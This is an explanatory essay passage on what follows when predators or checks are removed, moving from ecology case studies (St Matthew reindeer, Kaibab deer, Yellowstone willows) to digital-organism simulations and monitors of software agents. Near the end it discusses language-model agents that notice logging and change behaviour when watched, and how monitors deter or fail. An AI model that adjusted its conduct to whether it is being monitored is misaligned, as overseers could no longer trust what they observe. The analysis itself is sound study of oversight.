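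UC Santa Cruz's *What happens to ecosystems when you restore iconic top predators?* (2025) describes a review by the ecologist Chris Wilmers and colleagues of more than 170 studies of large carnivores in North America. They found that predators affect prey numbers more where the prey have nowhere else to go, as on islands, and where several predators hunt the same species at different stages of its life. In general, though, hunting by people, food, habitat and changes in land use all affect the numbers of deer, elk and moose more than wolves, bears and mountain lions do. The bottom-up view fits these animals much better than it fits those at Lago Guri.

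### Two famous crashes

None of these cases shows a population that multiplied, ate its food and then starved. Two others are famous for exactly that.

In August 1944, the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, in the Bering Sea. They were meant as an emergency food source, according to the Geophysical Institute's *When Reindeer Paradise Turned to Purgatory*. The Coast Guard soon left, and the island had no wolves to hunt the reindeer. Miller, Barry and Calvert's *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* gives counts of 1,350 reindeer in the summer of 1957, 6,000 in 1963 and 42 in 1966. All but one of the survivors were female, and by the 1980s no reindeer were left.

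St Matthew never had wolves, so its reindeer cannot show what happens when a predator disappears, but they may show overshoot in a population that never had one. David Klein, the ecologist who followed the herd, thought it had eaten most of the lichen it needed in winter. He found that the average weight of adult females fell by 38% between 1957 and 1963, and that of adult males by 43%. But the winter of 1963–64 was also exceptionally severe. The Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* describes a later reconstruction of the storms, in which the reindeer could hardly reach the remaining food. Klein had found the bones of unborn calves among their mothers' bones, which indicated that most of the pregnant females died around the time of the storms or shortly afterwards.

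Klein held that a lack of food and the weather together killed the herd. Miller and colleagues attribute the deaths much more to weather than he did. A herd running out of food should produce fewer calves and shrink over several years. But they calculate that this herd had about 60 calves for every 100 cows in both 1957 and 1963, and then almost every animal died in a single winter.

The counts give their argument some support. The herd grew from 29 animals to 1,350 in thirteen years, or about 34% a year, and then to 6,000 in the next six years, still about 28% a year. If a limit near 6,000 had already been restricting the herd, growth should have slowed much more.

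However, a limit that takes effect late would produce the same counts. The herd could keep growing while it ate lichen that had accumulated over decades, and births would not fall much until the lichen was gone. Klein later compared St Matthew with neighbouring Hall Island, which had never had reindeer, and found that St Matthew's lichens had only partially recovered. Only a second herd that met the same storms with its lichen intact could have settled the disagreement, and there wasn't one. The island's carrying capacity probably varied with the severity of the winter. It may have been able to feed 6,000 reindeer through a mild winter but only a small fraction of them through a bad one.

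The other famous crash did involve removing predators. In 1906, President Theodore Roosevelt created a game preserve on the Kaibab Plateau, on the north side of the Grand Canyon in Arizona. Over the following decades, government hunters killed hundreds of mountain lions, thousands of coyotes and the last few wolves. The deer multiplied, stripped the plants within their reach, and starved in large numbers in the mid-1920s. In 1943, the ecologist Aldo Leopold published a graph in which the herd grew from about 4,000 to 100,000 by 1924 and then shrank by 60% in two winters. Textbooks reprinted versions of this graph for decades, and Hairston and colleagues cited the herd as one of their examples.

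In 1970 the ecologist Graeme Caughley published a paper that re-examined the original estimates of the deer herd. Observers who visited the plateau in 1924 had put the herd at anywhere from 30,000 to 100,000, and Leopold's curve passed through the highest guess. Within one generation, the deer had also lost human hunters and a major competitor for food, as well as their animal predators. The preserve banned deer hunting, and ranchers cut their flocks from roughly 200,000 sheep in the late 1880s to a few thousand twenty years later. After Caughley's paper, many textbooks dropped the story.

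The Kaibab story has since regained some support. In *Was Aldo Leopold Right about the Kaibab Deer Herd?*, Dan Binkley and colleagues (2006) worked out the ages of aspen trees on the plateau and found unusually few that dated from the 1920s, as one would expect if very many deer had been eating the young shoots. This is good evidence that the herd became too big for its food, but it doesn't show how much of the herd's growth was due to the absence of lions, hunters or sheep.

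Populations can also crash after people add a predator. In 1960, wildlife managers put two pairs of wolves on Coronation Island, in south-eastern Alaska, which had many deer and no large predators. *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska*, by Klein, reports that the wolves increased to 13 in four years and sharply reduced the deer. By 1968 only one wolf was left, and deer survived only in rough terrain and dense cover. The wolves had outgrown their food supply, and the island was too small for either population to recover elsewhere on it.

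### How strong the effect usually is

Famous cases are a poor guide to what normally happens, because people study and retell the dramatic ones. Shurin, Borer and colleagues (2002), in *A cross-ecosystem comparison of the strength of trophic cascades*, collected 102 field experiments from six habitats. Nearly all were deliberate manipulations of predators, and the team measured each effect in the same way:

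effect = ln(N₊ / N₋)

N₊ is the amount of plants or herbivores with predators present, and N₋ is the amount without them. Zero means the predators made no difference.

On average, herbivores were more abundant without predators in every habitat. They were 17.3 times as abundant on the beds of lakes and ponds, 1.6 times on land and 1.4 times in streams. Plants responded less. On the seabed, mainly in kelp forests, there was 4.7 times as much plant life with predators as without. On land there was 1.1 times as much, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

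The averages are rough. The seabed figure comes from eight studies, five of which were natural experiments such as comparisons between islands. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 11 times. The interval for land runs from 7% less plant life with predators to 31% more. Results also vary greatly within a single habitat, and habitat type accounts for only 29% of the variation in how plants respond.

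Predators reduced herbivores on land about as much as in lakes and streams, but land plants barely benefited. *Tri‐trophic interactions*, a review of this literature, suggests that cascades are stronger in water because seaweeds and algae grow faster than land plants and are better to eat. It also notes that cascades are stronger where the predators are vertebrates and the food web is simple. Both findings limit how well the land average applies to wolves, because all 18 land experiments took place in grassland or farm fields and 15 of them used only invertebrate predators.

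The result can reverse in a food web with more levels. If a top predator mainly eats or frightens off smaller predators, removing it lets the smaller ones increase, an effect called mesopredator release. The herbivores may then become scarcer, and the plants may benefit. *Cascading effects of climate change on plankton community structure* reports a four-level experiment in which removing the top predator indirectly raised the density of the middle predators (a path coefficient of +0.38, where zero would mean no effect) and lowered that of the herbivores (−0.20).

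The effect seems modest among North American mammals. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that large carnivores reduce the numbers of smaller carnivores by about 18% on average. If that effect also held in reverse, losing the large carnivores would leave about 22% more of the smaller ones (1/0.82 is 1.22). The 18% estimate comes from correlations between the numbers of different species, so part of it could reflect places that suit one kind of carnivore and not another. The effect is clearer in some individual cases, such as pronghorn antelope and red foxes, which did better where larger carnivores returned and coyotes declined.

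### Did the wolves bring back the willows?

People can also restore predators, but they disagree about whether doing so undoes the damage from removing them. The longest debate concerns the willows of Yellowstone National Park.

By the 1920s, people had wiped out Yellowstone's wolves and left few cougars. There is little dispute that, as a result, elk browsing kept the willows and other woody plants along the streams of the park's northern range short for decades, even though people hunted elk outside the park and culled them inside it. The park brought wolves back in 1995 and 1996. Cougars and grizzly bears were recovering on their own at about the same time, and the number of elk fell.

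Ripple, Beschta and colleagues (2025), in *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction*, estimated how much the willows then grew. They used heights that two other ecologists, David Cooper and Tom Hobbs, had recorded between 2001 and 2020. The average willow was 92 centimetres tall at the start and 192 at the end, an increase of 2.1 times. But willows also spread as they grow, and most studies of cascades measure the total mass of plants, so Ripple's team converted each height into a crown volume, the space that the branches and leaves fill. Their formula, which came from other researchers' measurements of Yellowstone willows, amounts to

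V = 0.31 × h^3.25

where h is the height in metres and V the volume in cubic metres. Under this formula, a willow that doubles in height has about 9.5 times the volume. Average volume rose from 0.3 to 4.8 cubic metres, or 16 times, which the team reports as an increase of about 1,500%. They compared this with 114 effects on plants that Borer (2005) and colleagues had gathered from around the world, and found that Yellowstone's exceeded 82% of them. A later correction to the paper raised this to about 98%.

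MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade*, reject the estimate. Cooper helped to collect the heights, so he knows the data well but also has a stake in how people read them. The paper's main objection is that the formula is circular. The researchers behind it calculated each willow's volume from its height and two widths instead of measuring it directly, so it is unsurprising that they found height predicts volume very well.

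This objection seems right about the close fit but slightly overstated otherwise. If taller willows were no wider than short ones, volume would rise in proportion to height, and the exponent in the formula would be about 1. It is 3.25 because the measured widths also increased with height, which is real information about the willows used to derive the formula. But nobody measured the widths of the willows whose growth was in question, so converting their heights to volumes makes the same growth look much bigger without adding new evidence that they grew.

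The formula may also not fit these plants. It assumes a dome-shaped crown, and its creators warned that it would probably not work for willows that animals had browsed moderately or heavily. In almost every year, elk and bison had bitten an average of at least a quarter of the shoots in the Yellowstone plots. MacNulty and colleagues show photographs of tall but lopsided willows with large gaps in their crowns, and the formula would overestimate the volume of such plants.

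Their most damaging point is probably that only three of the 22 plots measured in 2020 had also been measured in 2001, so the comparison is largely between different plots. Nobody knows the 2001 average across all 22 plots. If it was 1.2 cubic metres instead of 0.3, the willows grew fourfold instead of sixteenfold. The same problem affects the simpler claim that average height doubled, since it comes from the same plots.

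MacNulty and colleagues add that Borer's collection assumed stable communities, while Yellowstone's is still changing. They argue that Ripple's team gave too little weight to hunters outside the park, who had also reduced the elk. Ripple and colleagues had acknowledged that the strongest design would compare the same places before and after the wolves returned, alongside places without wolves. They point instead to their earlier review of 24 studies of willows and other woody plants along streams in the park. All but two of the studies reported increases. Nearly half also looked at climate and water, and generally found that these were unlikely to explain the changes.

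The two camps have had a similar argument about aspen trees. Some surveys measured only the five tallest young aspens in each stand, which, according to MacNulty (2024), made the regrowth look four to seven times as large as random sampling did. Defenders of the method replied that it detects whether aspens have begun to recover, and MacNulty partly agrees. The dispute is therefore more about the size and extent of the cascade than about whether wolves have had any effect.

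Hobbs and Cooper had meanwhile tested the mechanism directly, in an experiment that began in 2001 at four sites on the northern range (DeLoss, 2024, *Apex predators not a quick fix for restoring ecosystems*). They fenced eight plots to keep browsing animals out. In some of the fenced plots and some of the open ones, they built artificial beaver dams from logs and pond liner to raise the water table. They left other plots alone, and in 2009 they added 21 more untouched plots to check that their results were typical of the landscape.

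The experiment tests whether wolves had reduced browsing enough for willows to recover. It does not compare places with and without wolves, because every plot was in a park that now had them. If the wolves had reduced browsing enough, and browsing was all that held the willows back, then willows on the open, undammed plots should have caught up with the others. Instead they remained short, while willows with both a fence and a dam grew more than three times as tall.

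The dams mattered because the streams had lost their beavers while the wolves were gone. Elk had eaten down the willows that beavers need for food and building material, so the beavers left. Without beaver dams to slow them, the streams cut deeper into the ground, and the water table dropped out of reach of the willows' roots. Bringing back wolves does not directly raise the water table.

An example with invented numbers shows how a place can get stuck in this way. Suppose that willows grow to three metres with plenty of groundwater but only one and a half without it, and that beavers settle only where willows are taller than two metres. A valley that has beavers keeps its water, its tall willows and therefore its beavers. If elk then eat the willows down to half a metre, the beavers leave and the water table falls. When wolves later reduce the elk to their old numbers, the willows grow back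 to only one and a half metres, too short to attract beavers. The valley has the same wolves and elk as before but a different landscape, which ecologists call hysteresis. Hobbs and Cooper's artificial dams in effect replaced the missing beaver dams.

Bison herds grew as the elk declined, and wolves rarely kill adult bison because of their size. *Bite‐DNA Shows Substantial Browsing on Willows (Salix spp.) by North American Bison* adds genetic evidence that bison eat a good deal of willow. The park's restored predators were therefore, to some extent, unable to control the animal that most needed controlling.

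The sixteenfold estimate should probably be set aside, but the critics do not show that the willows failed to grow. MacNulty and colleagues call the effects of the returning carnivores modest and variable from place to place. The two sides disagree less about reversal than their titles suggest. Ripple and colleagues also describe the sunken streams and missing beavers as a case of hysteresis, and say they measured only the strength of the cascade, not how far the ecosystem had recovered. Hobbs does not rule out a recovery over the next 40 years. Wilmers thinks that after large carnivores are put back, it could take 50 to 100 years or more to restore what their loss destroyed.

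Seaweeds responded much faster when otters returned to parts of Alaska. Kelp can grow back within a year once the urchins are gone, and the rock it grows on had not changed while the otters were absent. Restoring a predator therefore seems to work quickly when it removes the only obstacle to recovery, but slowly or not at all when the predator's absence has created other obstacles.

### How often each outcome follows

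Removing a predator often lets its prey increase, but overshoot, homogenization and collapse each need further conditions.

Removing a predator sometimes leads to homogenization. This requires that one species be able to take over something all its competitors need, such as rock or light, and that the predator was what had been stopping it. There is less reason to expect one species to take over where several are evenly matched, or where another predator feeds in the same way as the missing one. Even on Paine's shore, the number of species fell only among those competing for rock, while the number of other species rose.

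Collapse also sometimes follows, in the sense that the prey lose the plants they depend on. This is most likely on the seabed and on small islands, where the plants are easy to eat or the grazers cannot leave. It appears to be uncommon in open country on land, although Yellowstone's willows show that it can happen to particular plants over several decades. In this evidence, the populations freed from predators rarely collapse themselves.

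Overshoot followed by a crash has the weakest support of the outcomes of removing predators, although it is the one people most often associate with it. The Kaibab deer probably did overshoot, but for several reasons, and the St Matthew reindeer had no predators to lose. Such crashes may seem rare partly because of how ecologists look for them. When a study reported a series of measurements, Shurin and colleagues used only the last one, so a population that had boomed and crashed would have entered their data as a small population. They checked the series they had, and most seemed to have levelled off by the end, but some of the experiments lasted only days or weeks.

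Overshoot probably occurs when animals can eat their food much faster than it grows back. A reindeer herd that grows by 28% a year doubles in less than three years, while lichens can take decades to recover. The mussels at Mukkaw Bay could not overshoot in this way because mussels do not consume the rock they live on. Once they had covered it, new mussels had nowhere to settle, and the population stopped growing.

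## Whether the ecological results hold for digital organisms and software agents

Researchers can repeat an experiment on digital organisms with one condition changed, whereas nobody could repeat the winter on St Matthew Island with the lichen intact. Digital organisms are small programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for memory and processor time. A researcher can start two populations from the same state, add parasites to one, and see what changes. Software agents resemble these programs more than they resemble reindeer, but they differ from both in ways that affect the predictions.

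### A parasite that began as a copying error

*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Tierra, a virtual computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray created in the early 1990s, with memory for about 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. The program searched for the patterns that marked its beginning and end, used them to calculate its length, reserved a block of memory that size and copied itself into it. Once programs filled 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper began deleting them, starting mainly with the oldest and those that had made the most errors.

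Parasites arose in Tierra through mutation, without Ray designing them. A single flipped bit can turn the pattern that marks the copying routine into the one that marks the program's end. A program with this error calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lack the copying routine and cannot reproduce alone. But Tierra lets programs run one another's code, though not overwrite it, so the short program uses the copying routine of a full-length neighbour.

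When parasites crowd out their hosts, most parasites can no longer find a copying routine within reach. Their failed attempts count as errors, so the reaper deletes these parasites and the hosts recover. Ray found that the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of the predator–prey equations.

Ray then tested how parasites affect diversity. He switched off mutation and started a community of self-copying programs of twenty different lengths. After Tierra had executed 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest lengths remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 15 host lengths survived, along with the parasite. He thought this looked like a keystone effect, as with the starfish at Mukkaw Bay.

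He reports only one run of each kind, and he counted the lengths that survived without giving their shares of the population. Tierra's parasites also don't directly harm their hosts and affect them only by competing for space. That makes them closer to rivals than to predators, so this may be a case of one rival preventing the others from eliminating one another.

In longer runs, some hosts evolved a defence. When a parasite ran their copying routine, it copied the host's code instead of its own. These hosts drove the parasites extinct, and the community became genetically uniform. This fits the idea that checks preserve variety, but the new hosts were also so successful that their spread alone could explain the uniformity. Exploitation did not end with the parasites' extinction. The hosts came to rely on their neighbours to reproduce, and programs of only 27 instructions then evolved to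 take advantage of that.

### Parasites that search for mistakes

In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) used parasites in the search for sorting networks that need as few comparisons as possible. A sorting network puts a list in order through a fixed series of comparisons, each of which swaps two items if they are in the wrong order. For lists of 16 items, mathematicians and engineers had reduced the number of comparisons from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

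Hillis evolved populations of 65,536 networks that all began with the same 32 comparisons from known designs. In each generation, the half that did best on a sample of test lists produced the next generation. The population usually settled early on one design or a few equally good ones. The best network he found this way needed 65 comparisons.

He then let the tests evolve too. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists and scored a point for every list that the network at its location failed to sort. With these parasites, the best network needed 61 comparisons, one more than the best known design.

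The parasites helped because they spread wherever many networks had the same flaw. A common but imperfect design soon faced many tests that exposed its weakness, so it could not stay common for long. Random tests did not adapt, and after a few generations almost every viable network passed most of them.

Hillis therefore compared tests that adapted with tests that did not, so his result does not show how the networks would have fared with no tests at all. Some runs with parasites also lasted tens of thousands of generations, while those without lasted at most 5,000. The difference in length probably matters little, because runs with unchanging criteria tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations.

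Very strong parasites can be counterproductive. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) examines disengagement, which happens when one side wins so completely that selection stops working. If every sorting network fails every test, for example, they all get the same score and there is no basis for choosing between them. The results suggest that making parasites less virulent can help when sorting networks and their tests evolve together.

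### Removing the parasites halfway through

*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) reports the best removal experiment with digital organisms. The team used Avida, a later system in which programs obtain resources by performing logical functions. They rated the complexity of the nine functions from one to five by the minimum number of basic operations each needed. Harder functions earned no more resources than easy ones. A parasite could infect any host that performed at least one of the same functions, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time.

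The hardest function evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. In a third set of runs, the researchers repeated the first half of each parasite run, using the same random numbers, and then removed the parasites. This undid part of the parasites' effect. After another 250,000 of Avida's time units, these hosts were much less complex than hosts that had kept their parasites, but still more complex than hosts that had never had any.

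Complex functions helped hosts because fewer parasites could perform them, not because the functions were useful in themselves. Individual parasites could often perform four or five functions, including ones that hosts had mostly abandoned, so a host could rarely escape by going back to an old one. Hosts also became better at escaping. Mutations that switched a host from one function to another in a single step were more than ten times as common in populations that had evolved with parasites. Hendrycks's argument suggests much the same outcome for agents under constant attack.

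Zaman and colleagues also tested whether the parasites had to keep adapting. In some runs they froze the mix of parasite types from halfway through an earlier run. In others they replayed the changes from an earlier run, so the parasites varied over time but did not respond to the current hosts. Hosts in both treatments became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could respond. The replayed parasites also died out in 30 runs, including the 12 where the original parasites had died out. A monitor that applies the same rules every month resembles the frozen parasites, and on this evidence it would put some pressure on agents, but less than a monitor that learns.

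Parasites also preserved variety among the hosts. Avida keeps a complete family tree, so the team could find the last common ancestor of all the hosts alive at the end. With parasites, that ancestor typically lived 3% of the way through the run, which means several lineages survived almost from the beginning. Without parasites, it typically lived 70% of the way through, so the descendants of one fairly late host had replaced all the others. Parasites were most successful against common hosts, which gave rare hosts an advantage and stopped any one kind from taking over.

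How far this applies to living things is uncertain. *Environmental change makes robust ecological networks fragile* says that Avida's hosts and parasites behave much like those ecologists observe in nature, but that researchers had not explored the system's options for modelling predators and prey.

### Opponents that made programs more alike

Language models can now replace random mutation. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had a language model write and modify programs for Core War, a game in which programs compete inside a simulated computer. Code and data share the computer's 8,000 memory cells, so one program can overwrite another. A program loses when it has no running processes left, usually because an opponent has made them execute an instruction that terminates them.

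The scoring rewards both survival and killing. In a fight between two programs, two points accrue evenly over the game, and the programs alive at each moment share them. If both survive to the end, each gets one point. If one kills the other halfway through, the winner gets 1.5 and the loser 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. Together these specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the human programs, but on average each one beat or tied only 27.9%. The researchers then ran a longer contest from 96 starting programs. In each round, the language model evolved a new program to beat the previous winners, which stayed in the game unchanged.

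The winners gradually became better against human-written programs they had not faced before. They also became more alike in behaviour, which the researchers described by each program's scores against 317 human-written programs. The variation in these scores across the 96 runs fell from round to round, while the code remained as varied as before. So whether variety fell, by the measure used earlier, depends on whether one sorts the programs by behaviour or by code.

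The convergence was weak. It did not appear in every run and became clear only when the researchers pooled many runs. If the trend they fitted continued, complete convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the Avida result, because Zaman and colleagues studied lineages within one population, while Kumar and colleagues compared the winners of separate runs. The opponents also differed. Avida's parasites adapted to common hosts, which gave rare hosts an advantage. In Core War, the past winners did not change, and a program had to be good in general to beat them all. Checks that respond to common strategies may therefore preserve variety, while a growing collection of fixed checks may push agents towards the same all-round strategy.

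When each new program had to beat only the latest winner, the series contained many loops like rock-paper-scissors, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Including up to ten past winners as opponents reduced these loops by 77%.

However, the search method, not the opponents, preserved variety *during* each search. It saved the best program in each of many behavioural categories, so a good program of one kind could not displace all the others. When the researchers removed this protection, the search produced weaker programs, especially in later rounds. They used GPT-4.1 mini, which is far behind current models, although they report that larger models made little difference in early tests. The model also only wrote the programs, which could not themselves reason about their opponents as an agent might.

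### Weaker attacks and larger populations

We can't learn much about population growth from these experiments, because Hillis fixed the size of his populations, while Tierra's reaper and Avida's limit of 14,400 hosts capped theirs. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) let the numbers rise and fall freely. Their largest worlds had more than a million grid cells and over 60,000 agents, each controlled by its own small neural network. The agents had no assigned goal. They ate, moved, attacked and reproduced, and each offspring received a slightly altered copy of its parent's network.

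An agent needs water, energy and a material called biomass to reproduce. The total amount of biomass never changes. An agent carries the biomass it eats, and when it dies, the biomass returns to the cell where the agent was standing. Energy grows slowly on biomass that no agent has eaten. An agent can kill others and eat what they leave behind, so the attackers and their prey belong to the same population.

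For the experiment on attacks, the researchers used a smaller, all-ocean world of 256 by 256 cells. In the standard version, an attack does 10 points of damage, which is the most health an agent can have, so it kills every agent in the nine cells in front of the attacker. The study's main runs of this world had about 4,200 agents on average, holding 38% of all the biomass. They attacked about 1.4% of the time and killed about 0.76 agents per attack. Multiplying the two suggests that attacks killed roughly one agent in a hundred at each time step, and so seriously limited the population.

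The researchers then cut the damage to 5 points in four runs and to 2.5 in four others. At 5 points, agents attacked less often and killed fewer others per attack. The population grew larger, moved and ate more, and used more of the available biomass. Cutting the damage to 2.5 had little further effect. The runs lasted two million steps, and Bejjani and colleagues do not report a later crash in any of them.

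This is the release the logistic equation predicts, without the overshoot in the familiar story about deer. An overshoot was possible in principle, because a larger population needs more energy and leaves less uneaten biomass for energy to grow on. But the biomass becomes available again as soon as an agent dies, so the damage probably never lasts long enough to cause a crash, unlike the damage to the lichen on St Matthew.

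The experiment is a limited test of removal. The weaker attacks applied from the start of each run, so no population had adapted to strong attacks before they were weakened. The researchers also never reduced the damage to zero. Finally, when attacks are weak, being good at attacking gives agents little advantage, so the population evolves towards foraging, and some of the growth may have come from that change.

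The same study does contain many extinctions, but they have a different cause. On a map with a beach, the researchers turned attacks off and compared agents that could sense compass direction with agents that could not. Those that could not sometimes wandered onto land, failed to find the water again, and died. Each death moved some biomass from the sea to the beach. In one run, the amount on land had nearly doubled by step 50,000, and by step 125,000 almost all of the biomass was there. The last agent died at around step 185,000. The world still had plenty of food, but the agent could not reach any of it.

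In the 256-by-256 version of this world, all four populations without a compass died out and all four with one survived. The agents with a compass learned to walk inland, eat the stranded biomass and return. Neither group could attack, so attacks cannot explain the difference. Across 192 runs in two sizes of world, the extinction rate in the larger world was about a twenty-fifth of the rate in the smaller one. The populations that died out did so because their food had ended up in the wrong place, not because they had eaten too much. The unreleased locks at Cursor were a somewhat similar problem.

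Resources also largely determined how many agents a world could hold. Starting the beach world with 8,192 agents instead of 128 raised its later peak by only about 27%. But the average peak rose from 1,608 to 5,353 when half of the cells began with biomass instead of one in sixteen. This simulation supports parts of both the top-down and bottom-up views, since attackers kept the population below the limit set by the food supply.

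Results like these can depend heavily on the simulation's settings. In *Tuning Agent-Based Predator-Prey Models Toward Lotka-Volterra Dynamics*, Mandl, Chaturvedi and van Gerven (2026) simulated wolves and sheep with neural-network controllers. With randomly chosen settings, the two populations did not produce the sustained cycles of the Lotka-Volterra equations. The researchers got such cycles only after searching 2,400 combinations of 12 settings, penalizing those that led to extinction or reached the simulation's maximum population. They warn that small changes in models of this kind can cause runaway growth or collapse. A simulation in which an agent population crashes after losing its predators is therefore weak evidence unless the crash also occurs under a wide range of other settings.

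### Where software agents differ

The prediction of a release is weaker for agents because their numbers usually depend on operators' decisions rather than births. If fraudsters disappear from a market, the honest agents do not multiply by themselves. Their operators may notice that the agents have become more profitable and add more, or they may be content with the extra profit. A fixed budget prevents the number of agents from overshooting, though each agent could still consume more.

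Predictions about variety are less affected by this difference. Tierra and Hillis's experiment both capped numbers, as an operator might, and parasites still changed which programs filled the available places. The prediction of permanent loss is weaker for agents than for animals, because an operator who has saved the software can restart a collapsed population, although this would not bring back customers who had left or money the agents had lost.

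The starfish at Mukkaw Bay had many species to protect, and Avida's hosts kept producing new types through copying errors. But a thousand agents running on the same model with the same instructions may vary very little, in which case removing a rival or monitor cannot make them much more uniform. The prediction that losing a check causes homogenization therefore applies mainly where agents already differ, for example because their operators have given them different tools or instructions.

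Shared models also make it less likely that an attack will only thin out a population and leave resistant members to recover. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working against any given model. If a population is split equally among ten models and the attack succeeds or fails independently against each, it will disable 10% of the agents on average, and the chance that it disables all of them is one in ten billion. If all the agents use one model, the average loss is still 10%, but the chance of losing all of them is one in ten. A population of agents that share a model could thus be much more prone to sudden collapse than one would expect from its average losses, even with every check in place.

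*Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that a parasite in Avida gets its processor time only from its hosts. It therefore cannot outlast them. A monitor, by contrast, runs on its operator's budget and doesn't depend on the agents it watches for resources. Predator–prey equations link the predator and prey populations, and several of their predictions fail without that link.

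In the earlier example, 80 predators kept the prey at 200 in an environment with room for 1,000. Suppose that 80 monitors shut agents down at the same rate, but their number never changes. The population then settles where growth equals removals, at

N = K(1 − aP/r)

which is 1,000 × (1 − 0.8), or 200 again. But it now approaches that number smoothly, because no predators are multiplying and starving. The paradox of enrichment disappears for the same reason. A different problem takes its place. If the environment's capacity doubles to 2,000, extra predators would appear and hold the prey at 200, whereas 80 monitors would let the population rise to 400. An operator has to add monitors deliberately as the system grows.

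Monitors also have the advantage that they can keep working as their targets become scarce. A predator that depends on one kind of prey runs short of food when that prey is scarce, which tends to protect the last few. In this example, 100 monitors would be enough to drive the population they target to zero, which is useful if they target only fraudsters.

Paying monitors for each violation they catch, somewhat as Brin proposes, would make them more like predators, or like the parasites that Hillis scored on the flaws they found. They would have a reason to look hard for violations, but also to prefer that violations continue. Fraudsters live off their victims, so the predator–prey equations probably describe fraudsters better than monitors.

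Hosts in Avida could not foresee a parasite. They escaped only when a mutation happened to help, and the change then took generations to spread. An agent that runs on a language model can read a rule or notice that something is logging its actions, and change its behaviour at once. In Core War, too, a program's success could be partly predicted before it fought. Kumar and colleagues found that a simple statistical model, given only a numerical summary of a program's code, could explain 46% of the variation in how many human-written programs the program could beat or tie with.

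This weakens the prediction that a check matters in proportion to how many individuals it removes. A monitor that would catch enough violations to make them unprofitable, as in the earlier example of a fine, could deter them all. It would then catch nobody and might look like a waste of money. Counting kills is a reasonable way to start measuring the effect of attacks on Bejjani's agents, but counting the violations a monitor catches could be a very misleading measure of its effect.

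Foresight also makes it harder to predict when a population will respond to a removal. Prey increase after their predators have gone, at a speed that depends on how fast they breed. Agents might change their behaviour as soon as they learn that a monitor will be switched off, or carry on as before because they don't know it has gone. An experimenter who removes a monitor therefore also has to control what the agents believe about it.

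## Whether agents overuse resources or multiply when checks are removed

A population can overuse a resource because each agent takes too much or because there are too many agents. Most experiments with language-model agents fix the number of agents and measure how much they take. Very few remove a check partway through. More often, researchers compare groups that had the check from the start with groups that never had it, which shows whether the check matters but not how agents behave after losing it.

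### How a shared stock runs out

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated a village of agents that fish in one lake. In each round, an agent chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 and catches

h = αeR

where R is the stock of fish and α is how efficient fishing is. The fish that are left, R⁺, then multiply by logistic growth in rounds, so the stock at the start of the next round is

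R⁺ + rR⁺(1 − R⁺/K)

Regrowth is slow when few fish are left to breed or when the lake is nearly full. It is fastest when R⁺ is half the carrying capacity, K.

The difference between a harvest that lasts and one that doesn't can be small, as in a simpler case where the agents take a fixed total each round. Suppose K is 1,000, r is 0.6, and the lake holds 650 fish before the first harvest. If the agents take 150, they leave 500, which grow by 0.6 × 500 × 0.5 = 150. This brings the stock back to 650, so the agents can repeat the harvest indefinitely.

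If they take 200 instead, they leave 450, which grow by 148.5, so the next harvest starts from about 599. Later harvests start from 542, 477, 398, 293 and 143, so the seventh harvest empties the lake. This could happen even if only some of the ten agents are greedy, for example if five keep taking 15 each and the other five go from 15 to 25.

The agents get their full 200 fish in each of the first six harvests, so an agent that looked only at its own catch would have no warning of the collapse. They catch 1,343 fish in total, and a group taking 150 a round needs nine rounds to catch more. If an experiment stopped after eight rounds and measured only total catch, the group that destroyed its lake would score higher than the group that didn't.

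A take of 150 is also the most this lake can replace, so it leaves no margin. If a bad season cuts the stock from 650 to 600 and the agents keep taking 150, the stock falls very slowly at first, then quickly, and runs out at the 34th harvest. Many experiments with agents would end long before then.

The lake in Gupta and colleagues' model is harder to empty, because the same effort catches fewer fish as the stock falls. With the same K and r, agents that start by taking 200 of the 650 fish, or 31%, and keep up the same effort do not empty it. The stock settles near 375 and the catch near 115, which is less than they would have caught with more restraint. The stock falls to zero only if they take more than r/(1 + r) of it each round, which is 37.5% here, or about 17% if r is 0.2. Computing budgets lack this protection, because spending does not get harder as the money runs out.

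### Switching off punishment

Gupta and colleagues ran the most direct test of removing a check from a population that shares a resource. Their ten agents followed numerical rules and used no language model. Each agent has its own limit on how much anyone should catch, and the median of these limits becomes the group's norm. In every round, each agent picks another at random, may inspect its catch, and may punish it for exceeding the norm. Punishment takes 10 units from the offender's savings in some runs and 14 in others. Agents tend to copy the strategies of agents with larger savings, and an agent whose savings fall below zero starves.

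In these runs the lake could hold 300 fish and the growth rate r was 0.6, so at most 45 fish could be replaced each round, or 4.5 per agent. If an offender's visitors inspect and punish it half the time, its chance of being punished in a given round is about 40%, and its average loss is 4 units at the lower penalty and 5.6 at the higher one. Taking twice its share would gain it 4.5 units. Under these assumptions, overfishing brings a small net gain at the lower penalty and a net loss at the higher one.

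The researchers switched off punishment at step 15 in some runs and left it on in others. In the runs where they switched it off, cooperation collapsed faster and the fish stock ran down faster. Imitation probably spread heavy fishing, because without penalties the agents that fish hardest tend to have the largest savings, and the others copy them. Hendrycks similarly expects less scrupulous designs to spread.

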